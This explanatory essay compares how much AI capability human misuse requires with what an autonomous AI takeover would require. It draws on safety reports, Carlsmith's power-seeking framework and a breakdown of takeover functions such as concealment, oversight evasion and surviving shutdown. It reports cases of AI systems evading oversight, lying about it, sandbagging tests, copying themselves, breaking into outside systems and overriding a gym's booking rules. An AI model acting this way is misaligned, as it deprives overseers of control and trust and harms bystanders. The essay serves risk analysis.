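# Why human-directed misuse needs far fewer AI capabilities than autonomous AI takeover

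## What is the difference between misusing an AI and an AI taking over?

People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence worry both that a person may use an AI system to do great harm and that an AI system may do great harm that no person wanted. In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, said science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

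Suppose a man with a grudge and a year of college biology wants to release a dangerous pathogen. He has money, a rented room, a car and patience, but he does not understand the science. So he asks a chatbot to explain it and point out his errors. The chatbot has no aims in the matter and only answers his questions.

Suppose a company lets an AI system run its computers, and training has left the system with a goal nobody chose. Without anyone asking it to, the system copies itself to machines outside the company, hides the copies, earns money and, over several years, gains so much influence over industry and government that people can no longer switch it off or overrule it.

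The man's plan is *misuse*, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which experts warned that biological misuse requires less expertise as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design. The company's runaway system is a case of *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, in pursuit of goals no human gave them.

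Each part of the takeover definition excludes some cases. A system that causes a week of blackouts before engineers shut it down has not gained lasting power. A dictator who rules through obedient AI systems has taken power himself, and since the goals are his, the harm is misuse on an enormous scale. People might also hand over one decision after another out of convenience until they are no longer in control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research, uses a separate term for this, "passive" loss of control.

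### What counts as losing control

Takeover is one form of *loss of control*, and writers disagree about how much else that term covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, common definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition, in which humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses wording close to the European code's.

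The difference in wording affects how real incidents are classified. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input. According to *‘Significant loss of control’* in Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this as an example of the "significant loss of control events" already happening. He is right under the European or UN wording, but probably not under that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people did stop the agents.

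The narrower sense of "loss of control" is more useful for comparing routes to catastrophe. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it for much the same reason, reserving the term for scenarios of catastrophic or existential scale. Loss of control in this sense, of which takeover is the extreme case, means that AI systems act outside human control and that people can regain control only with great difficulty or not at all.

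### Capability, disposition and uplift

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when it tries or is asked. A *disposition*, which researchers often call a propensity, is what the system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, and is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. The paper also reports an experiment with new tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity produced predictable differences in task performance.

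Misuse and loss of control have different requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: the AI system must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Someone who wants to use a chatbot to help make a pathogen needs one that has the relevant knowledge and will share it. He supplies the harmful intent himself, so a system with no propensity to cause harm would still help him if it failed to recognize his purpose or he found a way around its refusals.

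The relevant measure for misuse is *uplift*, the amount by which using AI raises a person's chance of success. Suppose 5 of 100 *novices*, people with little or no training in the field, succeed at a laboratory task using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 succeed using the internet and an AI system. The uplift is ten percentage points, which triples the success rate. An AI system might have a lot of knowledge about viruses and still give no uplift to a professional virologist, or to a novice who could find the same facts in a library.

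California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, Senate Bill 53, uses the same comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public could get it another way, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. AI developers also build this comparison into their safety policies through *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards.

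Takeover has no such baseline, because there is no human user whose abilities the AI is increasing. It depends on whether the system's own abilities, plus any help it can get, are enough. A test for misuse risk therefore has to compare people with and without the AI, while a test for takeover risk has to measure how far the system gets by itself. A single score for "dangerousness" would not distinguish the two risks.

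### Sorting risks by who intends the harm

The line between the man's case and the company's runs along intent, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind has made that a general scheme. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, grouped AI risks by features such as "which actor, if any, has bad intent". They arrived at four areas:

- **Misuse.** A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure.
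- **Misalignment.** The AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that stand up to human checking even though the system has the information that they are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The AI system causes harm without "knowing" it. An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it was unaware that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

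Shah and colleagues chose this division because the defenses differ. A developer can restrict a bad user's access, watch for suspicious requests and guard the model from theft. Defending against a misaligned system requires better oversight in training, and then security that treats the system as an untrusted insider. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering handles them fairly well, and structural risks because those often call for new norms and institutions. Takeover falls under misalignment. Their definition of misuse leaves out a developer or government that uses its own system to cause harm, since that use is not against the developer's intent. The plainer definition, harm that a person intends, covers that case.

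Shah and colleagues use "know" in a technical sense. The reason for the harm must lie in the AI system or its training, so that one could in principle predict the harm from there. A system that jokes about death to a user, unaware that the user is at a funeral, doesn't meet this definition. An AI system's "intent" likewise means its disposition. Some people object to any talk of an AI system intending or knowing things. "AI agents don't go rogue. That's something only humans do," a scholar of technology law wrote in Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026). The scholar argues that the word "rogue" makes the companies look helpless, when anyone who leaves software without limits should expect it to try every available way of reaching its objective. This is a fair point about blame, but it does less damage to the scheme, because the definition of "know" doesn't require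 an inner life.

Making an AI less likely to take over can make it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks if it doesn't share our goals, but that advanced AI that serves its users' goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since some users have terrible goals. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

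### When the person walks away

Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas overlap. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The overlap can also start with a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people ought to have less control over AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also allows that misuse can lead to misalignment.

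The line between misuse and takeover can blur even when nobody intends harm. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and canceled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. The man never asked it to break in, so this looks like a very minor case of misalignment.

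If he instead tells the agent to get him in whatever it takes and goes to bed, he has invited rule-breaking without choosing any particular breach. Or he might hold a grudge and tell the agent to ruin the gym, and overnight it also cripples the payment company that serves a thousand other gyms. He would have intended harm, but not that harm, and he would have been asleep when it happened. John Thickstun, a computer scientist interviewed by Anadolu, considers it the defining feature of agents that they keep working after the human steps away.

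The Hugging Face break-in is a similar case on a larger scale. People at OpenAI launched the agents, but "no human directed the individual steps", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Senate Bill 53 deals with such cases regardless of what the user wanted. The law has a category for conduct "with no meaningful human oversight", which covers cyberattacks and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. It has separate categories for expert-level help with weapons and for models that evade their developer's or user's control.

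A case is misuse if the goal comes from a human and takeover if it comes from the AI system. A *function* is any job that must get done on the way to a catastrophe, whoever does it, such as forming the intent, planning, supplying knowledge, or doing physical work. A *route* is one way of reaching the catastrophe, described by the functions it requires. How capable the AI system must be depends on how many of these functions it must perform. An attacker who types one instruction and leaves has committed misuse by any definition, but his AI agent needs nearly the same range of abilities as it would if it were pursuing its own goal.

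### Mass death and the loss of the future

Misuse and takeover also tend to differ in how much they destroy. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Senate Bill 53 counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Shah and colleagues use a looser term, "severe harm", and decline to set a threshold. A fatal self-driving car crash would not qualify, since fatal crashes happen regularly anyway. They treat existential risks, which permanently destroy humanity, as the most extreme harms.

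An *existential catastrophe*, in the broad sense, either ends humanity or closes off its future for good. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential, because billions of survivors could still rebuild. A takeover might kill nobody at first, but it is lasting by definition, and humanity would lose its future if people never regained the power to decide their own affairs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly notes that if people cannot regain control, the outcome need not be extinction, but it would be "locked-in indefinitely".

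Misuse tends to involve smaller harms than AI takeover, but there are exceptions. A sufficiently bad pathogen could threaten everyone, a tyrant could use AI to make his rule permanent, and an AI system could escape human control, kill thousands and then fail to take over. The tendency is still strong enough that a fair comparison should state the size of the harm. If misuse means causing 50 casualties while takeover means subduing the whole species, misuse will need fewer capabilities partly because the task is smaller. Two people could also agree about what every AI system can do and still rank the dangers differently, because one is counting deaths in the next ten years and the other cares most about whether humanity has a future.

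### The claim

A person who sets out to cause a catastrophe supplies the intent, the plan, the physical labor and the access, so an AI system may need to add only what that person lacks, such as expert knowledge. An AI system trying to take over would have to supply all of these itself or get them from people, so it would need many capabilities working together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these include the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures.

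That argument could fail in three ways. First, would-be attackers may not be able to supply everything the AI doesn't. The man in the rented room has the intent and the car, but he may be hopeless at lab work, which a chatbot cannot do for him. Second, one AI capability may not be enough, if explaining the science also requires spotting his errors from poor descriptions, planning around shortages and keeping him at it for months. Third, misuse may not come sooner than takeover just because it needs fewer AI capabilities. A single capability can be hard to build or easy to restrict, and people who want mass death are rare, while the dozen others needed for takeover might arrive together because companies are training AI systems to do ordinary jobs.

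## What would an AI need to take over without human help?

The man in the rented room wants a chatbot to fill a gap in his knowledge. The company's runaway system has nobody to fill its gaps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, described the kind of system that could pose this danger. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave it three properties:

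- *Advanced capability.* It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* That model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

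A chess program plans well, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A chatbot that drafts a coup for a novelist may understand power quite well, but it isn't carrying out the plan. To qualify, a system only has to outperform the best humans at some important tasks, not at everything.

These properties make a takeover conceivable, but Carlsmith's argument needs several more steps. People must have strong incentives to build such systems. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways must be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive. Some of the systems must then cause more than $1 trillion in damage by seeking power, and this must grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. In April 2021, he put the chance that all this would happen by 2070 and amount to an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent.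 By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10 percent. He called the original figure "highly-unstable", and it is best read as a statement of how worried he was.

### When would an attempt be worth making?

A system could have all three properties and never try to take over. Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an attempt to be rational by the system's own standards. He took up this question in a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, and refined his answer in a 2025 series on the alignment problem, where he admitted that some of his earlier work had left the link between goals and power-seeking too vague. He uses "values" and "prefers" to describe the criteria by which an AI picks one plan over another.

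Some of his prerequisites concern agency. The system must be able to search for plans and choose among them, and its behavior in the case at hand must come from that process. It must be coherent enough to carry out its plans, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Its search must also include the option of taking over, which planning for an ordinary task normally doesn't.

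Other requirements concern the system's goals. They must be about outcomes in the world, and those outcomes must be far enough in the future that the system has time to gain power and then use it. A takeover that needs a year doesn't help a system whose only goal is to deliver coffee in five minutes.

Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions. AI companies are aiming for most of the rest, because an assistant that can run a company or design and carry out an experiment has to plan, persist and care about results. He is less sure about the time horizon. Many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for a system whose concerns extend indefinitely into the future, although a system could develop such concerns by accident in training.

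That leaves the incentives. His example is an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. If it works she gets about $10 million, but she has to flee abroad and live under another identity, and she puts her chances at roughly even. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears failure. Written as a formula, an attempt is rational if

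p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is the value of what success brings, I is the dislike of what one must do to get there, F is the dislike of failure, and S is the value of the best alternative that doesn't involve going rogue.

Suppose an AI system's A is 100, its I is 20, its F is 60 and its S is 30. With a 50 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 10, which is less than the 30 the system gets by behaving. At 90 percent the attempt is worth 66, so the system makes it. The switch comes at about 64 percent, with no change in the system's goals. Good behavior from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger system with the same goals would behave, and a takeover can depend on how well people have guarded their institutions as well as on what the system wants.

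The classic case for AI risk largely skips this calculation by assuming a system so powerful that it could take over easily and in many different ways. If p is close to 1, the system has little reason to fear failure, and if there are many paths, it can choose one that it doesn't mind taking. The only remaining question is whether ruling the world would get it any more of what it wants, and for almost any goal the answer may be yes. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagined the AI would have to risk or give up to take over.

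Without that assumption, the argument is harder to make. Taking over might damage what the system would gain, just as someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom may not want one he first has to destroy with nuclear weapons. The system might also have other motives for leaving things as they are.

Mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions a certain kind of learning agent could be given, the best policy keeps many options open, which is a form of power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines that theorem and an earlier one, and argues that such results don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. A result about most possible goals doesn't show which goals training will produce, because developers select among goals, however imperfectly. Ben Garfinkel makes the comparison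 that cars mostly work even though most arrangements of car parts wouldn't. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select well enough.

### Seven capabilities

Carlsmith leaves "advanced capability" deliberately broad. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) break the requirement down into abilities that researchers can test. They list seven that could matter for loss of control:

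- *Agentic capabilities:* acting independently, using many tools, delegating tasks, and pursuing short- and long-term goals despite obstacles.
- *Deception:* systematically causing others to hold false beliefs, including about the system's own aims.
- *Theory of mind:* inferring and predicting what people believe, what moves them and how they reason.
- *Situational awareness:* using information about itself, how people can modify it, and where it is running, such as whether it is in a test.
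- *Oversight evasion:* getting around monitoring or disabling it.
- *Persuasion:* convincing people to do or believe things.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation:* making or maintaining copies or variants of itself in varied conditions.

They don't present the list as complete, and they say that experts disagree about which combination of abilities is necessary and how strong each has to be. So the ratio of seven capabilities for takeover to one for misuse is not a reliable measurement. Someone else could divide the same abilities into four or fifteen. Some of the abilities are also more specific to takeover than others. A swindler could make good use of an AI system that is persuasive, but would have little use for one that can tell when its developer is testing it.

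The abilities do have to work together. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require a system to use several of them in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. An AI system that is very good at deception but loses track of its plan after a day would fail.

Even the full set of capabilities isn't enough unless the AI also has a harmful disposition and is deployed where it can act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of a deployment that affect the danger. The first is how critical the surrounding systems are, for example whether they run a power grid or a bank. The second is the AI's access to channels through which it can affect the world, such as the internet or rented computers. The third is its permissions, such as authority to run code or move money. An agent that manages a company's cloud computers has ways to copy itself that a customer-service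 chatbot lacks. Competition pushes companies to grant access and permissions early, because those that hold back lose time and money.

### How much of this do current systems have?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but far less than loss of control would require. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Models also scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights. Outside the laboratory, models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Agents also failed on long tasks and often couldn't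 recover when something unexpected happened. The finding about agents is the most likely to be out of date, since it predates the Hugging Face break-in.

Two later papers assess how strong such evidence is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that writers on loss of control treat as necessary for it. Three co-authors independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, whether it measured all of it, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. If a study did badly enough on any one of these, they classed its evidence as "speculative", regardless of what it found.

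No property was rated "highly plausible". Six were rated "weakly plausible": agency, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation (resisting shutdown), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score the system) and goal misgeneralization (learning a wrong goal that happened to produce the right behavior in training). Deception had the broadest support, though it remains unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern that the artificial prompts invited. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the only two studies had conflicting results.

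Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", while Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when they are being tested. The findings can be reconciled because Uuk and colleagues were asking partly whether a model knows facts about itself, and existing studies can't separate such knowledge from facts memorized in training. They also note that this rating is the most sensitive to scoring. Stricter scoring makes it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". For a takeover, noticing a test matters more than self-description, and the evidence that models can notice tests seems stronger.

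"Weakly plausible" is a grade of the evidence's quality, not a probability. Uuk and colleagues reviewed only systems available up to mid-2025, and they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favors striking results. They also don't merge the eight verdicts into one, arguing that the properties may be necessary but not sufficient together and that nobody has a validated model of how they combine.

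Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose such a model in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, the means and weak control, and they divide the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They use 29 tasks to test 13 aspects across these three components, from power-seeking and flattery to hacking skill and sabotage, and then multiply the three component scores.

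Because the scores are multiplied, one low score sharply lowers the result. A model that scores 0.8 on motive, 0.8 on capability and 0.1 on evasion gets 0.064, the same as a model that scores 0.4 on all three, even though the first model's average is much higher. This fits the idea that a system with bad motives and great skill can still be contained if it can't get past its monitors.

To check the score, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in contained environments. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and another AI model missed it when auditing the record afterwards. The score's correlation with the average failure rate was 0.84 across models. Across individual pairs of model and scenario it was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation there. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini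 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. In the Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning raised both capability and misaligned motives.

The result supports treating capability and disposition separately, but it is weaker as a forecast. The same team designed the score and the scenarios, and built each scenario from aspects that the score measures, so some correlation was likely from the start. The sample of thirteen models is small. A model also earns points for "misaligned motive" if it flatters its user or explores beyond its task, although neither habit is close to wanting to rule people.

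### The functions of a takeover

Carlsmith's prerequisites and the seven capabilities describe what a system must be like. A takeover also requires things such as money, computers and physical work, which neither list spells out. The table groups all of these by function and separates what the AI must be able to do, what it must tend to do, and what the world around it must allow.

| Function | Capability | Disposition | Circumstance |
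|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | – | Cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful | – |
| Seeing the opening | Understands its own situation and what power would bring | – | – |
| Deciding to try | Judges its chances well | Prefers the gamble to its best harmless option | Odds of success, and how good the harmless option is |
| Planning and execution | Carries out long plans despite obstacles | Keeps to one aim over time | – |
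| Access | Breaks into systems, if nobody lets it in | – | Deployment on critical systems, with broad permissions |
| Concealment | Deceives people and evades monitoring | Has no strong aversion to deceiving | How closely people and other AI systems watch |
| Money and computing power | Earns, steals or borrows them | – | Sellers who don't check their customers |
| Physical work | Runs machines, or gets people to help | – | Widespread automation, or willing people |
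| Surviving shutdown | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | Resists shutdown | Computers beyond its owner's reach |
| Defeating countermeasures | Outmatches those trying to regain control | – | Strength and unity of the defenders |

Nine of the ten functions require some capability, which supports the claim that takeover needs many capabilities. Seven also depend on circumstances, many of which people control. A developer who can't tell whether a model has dangerous goals can still deny it permissions, watch it closely and make cloud providers check who is renting. But as companies hand more factories, accounts and networks to automated systems, a future system could reach the same position with less skill than it would need today.

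The rows also depend on each other. Better concealment improves the odds of success, which can change the decision to try. A system with plenty of money has less need to steal computing power. So adding up the rows, or multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent, would give a misleading figure.

### Why a takeover has to last

A single destructive act requires nothing like the bottom rows of the table. If the man in the rented room releases a pathogen and it spreads, people will keep getting sick even if the police arrest him the next morning. He has to stay hidden only while he prepares. A takeover, by definition, isn't complete until people can't reverse it, so the runaway system has to keep its position while engineers revoke its passwords, cloud companies hunt for its copies, banks freeze its accounts and governments use armies or other AI systems to stop it.

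Carlsmith contrasts AI power-seeking with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but is passive. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to repair the damage. That is a reason to fear it more, but also to expect it to have a harder time, because the people opposing it would have chances to win.

Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the system and shutting it down for good. It would have a 95 percent chance of lasting one month but only about a 16 percent chance of lasting three years (0.95^36 ≈ 0.16). An attacker who needs one month therefore has better odds than one who needs three years, even if he is no better at hiding.

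The monthly risk to the AI wouldn't stay constant, though. It would probably be highest in the early months, when the AI has few copies and little money. Later, defenders might have to find every copy at once, and the risk could fall close to zero if the AI gained control of the means of finding them. A fast takeover would also leave less time for resistance. This is why so much of the literature focuses on a single system with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks it is disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have such a lead if progress were extremely rapid. But he points out that slightly weaker AI systems would already have spent time improving security and monitoring by then, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own.

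His optimism depends on those other AI systems, as he acknowledges. If people rely on AI systems to guard against one another, those systems could join forces, or each could stop following instructions for its own reasons. He calls the wider danger "global vulnerability", a condition in which humans stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because efforts to restrict their options succeed.

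Killing everyone would end human resistance, but the AI's computers would still need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Without people, it would need machines that could supply all of these. An AI that wiped out humanity before such machines existed would probably shut down soon afterwards.

Researchers have almost no direct evidence about this part of a takeover. The simulations by Huang and colleagues score a single run that ends with an audit, and they don't include people fighting back over months. A realistic test would require letting a system resist a serious attempt to remove it from real networks. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may be unable to produce strong evidence of real-world behavior for the most dangerous properties.

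## What does a human attacker supply that the AI need not have?

A person who misuses an AI system does some of the work that an AI acting alone would have to do itself. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, long-term planning and self-copying, and expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of them. But they add that sometimes "specific capabilities can be supplied by the user", or by hired workers or other AI systems.

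The argument has four steps:

1. A route to catastrophe requires a set of functions, F.
2. The attacker can perform some of them well enough. Call these H.
3. He can buy or hire others. Call these B.
4. The AI has to cover only what remains, F − H − B.

Suppose a route requires eight functions, and the attacker can perform five and pay for two. The AI must cover the remaining one. An AI working alone with the same money would have to cover six. On any single route, the attacker's AI never has more functions to cover than an AI working alone, and it usually has fewer.

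The claim that an AI needs fewer capabilities when a human attacker supplies some of them is close to a truism, and it holds only for a single route. A takeover requires more capabilities than a single attack because it has to last.

"Well enough" is also imprecise, because people perform functions to different degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accounts for this by treating an assisted user's effective capability as dependent on the user's own capability, the AI's capability, and the user's access to the outside world. The paper doesn't estimate this relationship or assume that AI assistance always increases capability. An AI that gives confident but often wrong advice could leave a user worse off than a textbook would.

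When the AI supplies the knowledge and a human does the physical work, the AI also has to coach the human. A scientist who understands an experiment and carries it out herself can see what went wrong. A novice has to describe what he sees to the AI, which must guess the problem from a poor description and explain the fix in words he can follow.

### Four attackers

How much the AI must supply depends on who the attacker is. The table shows who supplies each function in four cases, for a generic attack meant to kill a great many people.

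| Function | Lone novice | Trained specialist | Organized group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Novice | Specialist | Leaders | Government |
| Target | Novice | Specialist | Leaders | Government |
| Plan | Novice, with much help from the AI | Specialist, with some help | Members | Military or intelligence staff |
| Money | Novice's savings | Specialist's savings | Pooled funds | Public budget |
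| Materials | Novice, if anyone will sell to him | Specialist, perhaps through her job | Members and suppliers | State laboratories and industry |
| Knowledge | AI | Specialist in her own field, AI outside it | Recruits, or AI where the group has none | Staff experts, AI beyond their level |
| Physical work | Novice, unskilled | Specialist, skilled | Members of mixed skill | Trained staff |
| Concealment | Novice, with nobody to betray him | Specialist, among watchful colleagues | Members, any of whom may talk | Security services |
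| **Left for the AI** | Expert advice, coaching and much of the planning | Advice in neighboring fields | The expert the group couldn't recruit | Research as good as that of the world's best teams |

**Novices** are the attackers that AI companies' most immediate safeguards are meant to stop. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a novice as someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. The AI takes the place of an expert adviser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, similarly sets a threshold at models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree.

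Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the "disturbed loner" will rise to "the capability level of the PhD virologist" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*). This claim goes further than the substitution argument. A chatbot could give the loner a virologist's knowledge, but a virologist's capability also includes years of lab experience and a workplace that suppliers trust.

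Karnofsky's account suggests a test of whether expert advice is what the novice lacks. A human expert tries to guide a beginner through a harmless task of similar difficulty over chat, where the two can exchange messages, pictures and video. If the expert can't get the beginner through it, an AI that merely matches her won't either, and the obstacle must be something other than knowledge.

**The specialist** needs less help. She already has the knowledge and practical skill in her own field, where the AI's advice may add nothing. But a mass-casualty attack can require several kinds of expertise, and few people have them all. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework, which Karnofsky quotes, covered a model that "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector". Anthropic's current thresholds cover people with basic technical backgrounds and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams",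 so a lone expert falls somewhere between them. This gap matters because she starts much closer to success than the novice does. Tripling a one-in-a-thousand chance of success adds less danger than raising a one-in-ten chance by half.

An organized group can pool money and divide the work, but every recruit might reveal the plan. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that AI-assisted planning combines the adaptability of human guidance with the secrecy of working alone. A group could ask a model for help instead of approaching a chemist or an engineer who might report it.

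Groups have other ways to fill such gaps, though. Kempkey and colleagues report that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 107 the year after. The count for 2022 was 233, and the cartels passed that figure within the first six months of 2023, with 260. Cartel operatives have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, although the attacks were increasing before those reports appeared. They conclude that human skill is what has moved from the battlefield to the cartels so far. Public AI tools don't teach people how to use a weapon under real conditions and evade countermeasures, as a conflict zone does.

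Even a group with money and recruits may not have everything on the list. Shevlane and colleagues note that well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

**A state** supplies nearly everything, and the AI's role is to provide top-level expertise. Karnofsky's separate tripwire for states is a model that could bring several moderately resourced national weapons programs up to the level of a well-funded team of top experts. Such programs already have laboratories, staff and secrecy, but may struggle to get the best scientists. Karnofsky points out that working with an AI could be easier and less risky than recruiting them for a secret project. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs.

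His precedent for testing this is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. It tested only the knowledge function, since designing a weapon on paper doesn't require obtaining fissile material. For hacking, he divides the work between the AI and the attacker even more explicitly. The AI would bring a middling state's remote operations up to the standard of the top intelligence services, while the state would still have to recruit insiders and get physically close to a target.

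The number of functions left to the AI is a poor guide to how advanced it must be. From left to right in the table, the AI covers fewer functions but must perform them better. Advising a novice takes roughly the competence of an existing expert, while improving on a state program takes the competence of the world's best experts. Stronger attackers may also aim to do more damage. Anthropic's threshold for expert-backed teams concerns weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

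### When a person supplies the planning

In one version of the argument, the human supplies money and labor as well as agentic planning and strategic awareness, which are two of the three properties that Carlsmith thinks make a system dangerous.

In this version of Bostrom's paperclip story, the system is superb at optimizing production but cannot strategize and does not understand its own situation. A man who wants power breaks his plan into steps that suit the system's strengths, guides it wherever strategic judgment is needed, hides the operation, and expands it as his power grows. Everyone else ends up dead or as powerless as in the original.

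In a more realistic version, an intelligence agency takes the man's place. Its AI is extraordinarily good at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis, but never sets its own goals. The agency's staff direct it to infiltrate foreign governments and create needs that only the agency can meet. The staff also decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures.

The altered story shows that a catastrophe can happen without the AI having all three properties. Whether the properties can be separated in practice depends on the skill in question. A system can be excellent at finding software flaws while knowing nothing about power. But to beat the best human analysts at predicting how a rival government would respond to a power grab, a system needs an accurate model of what gaining power leads to, which is how Carlsmith defines strategic awareness. If the agency used such a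 system, its staff would supply the intent and the final decisions, but much less of the understanding than the story implies.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a historical example. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence, spent years planning and coordinated the operation. The worm had no goals or understanding of its purpose, but it provided the narrow technical capability needed to break machines inside a closely guarded plant.

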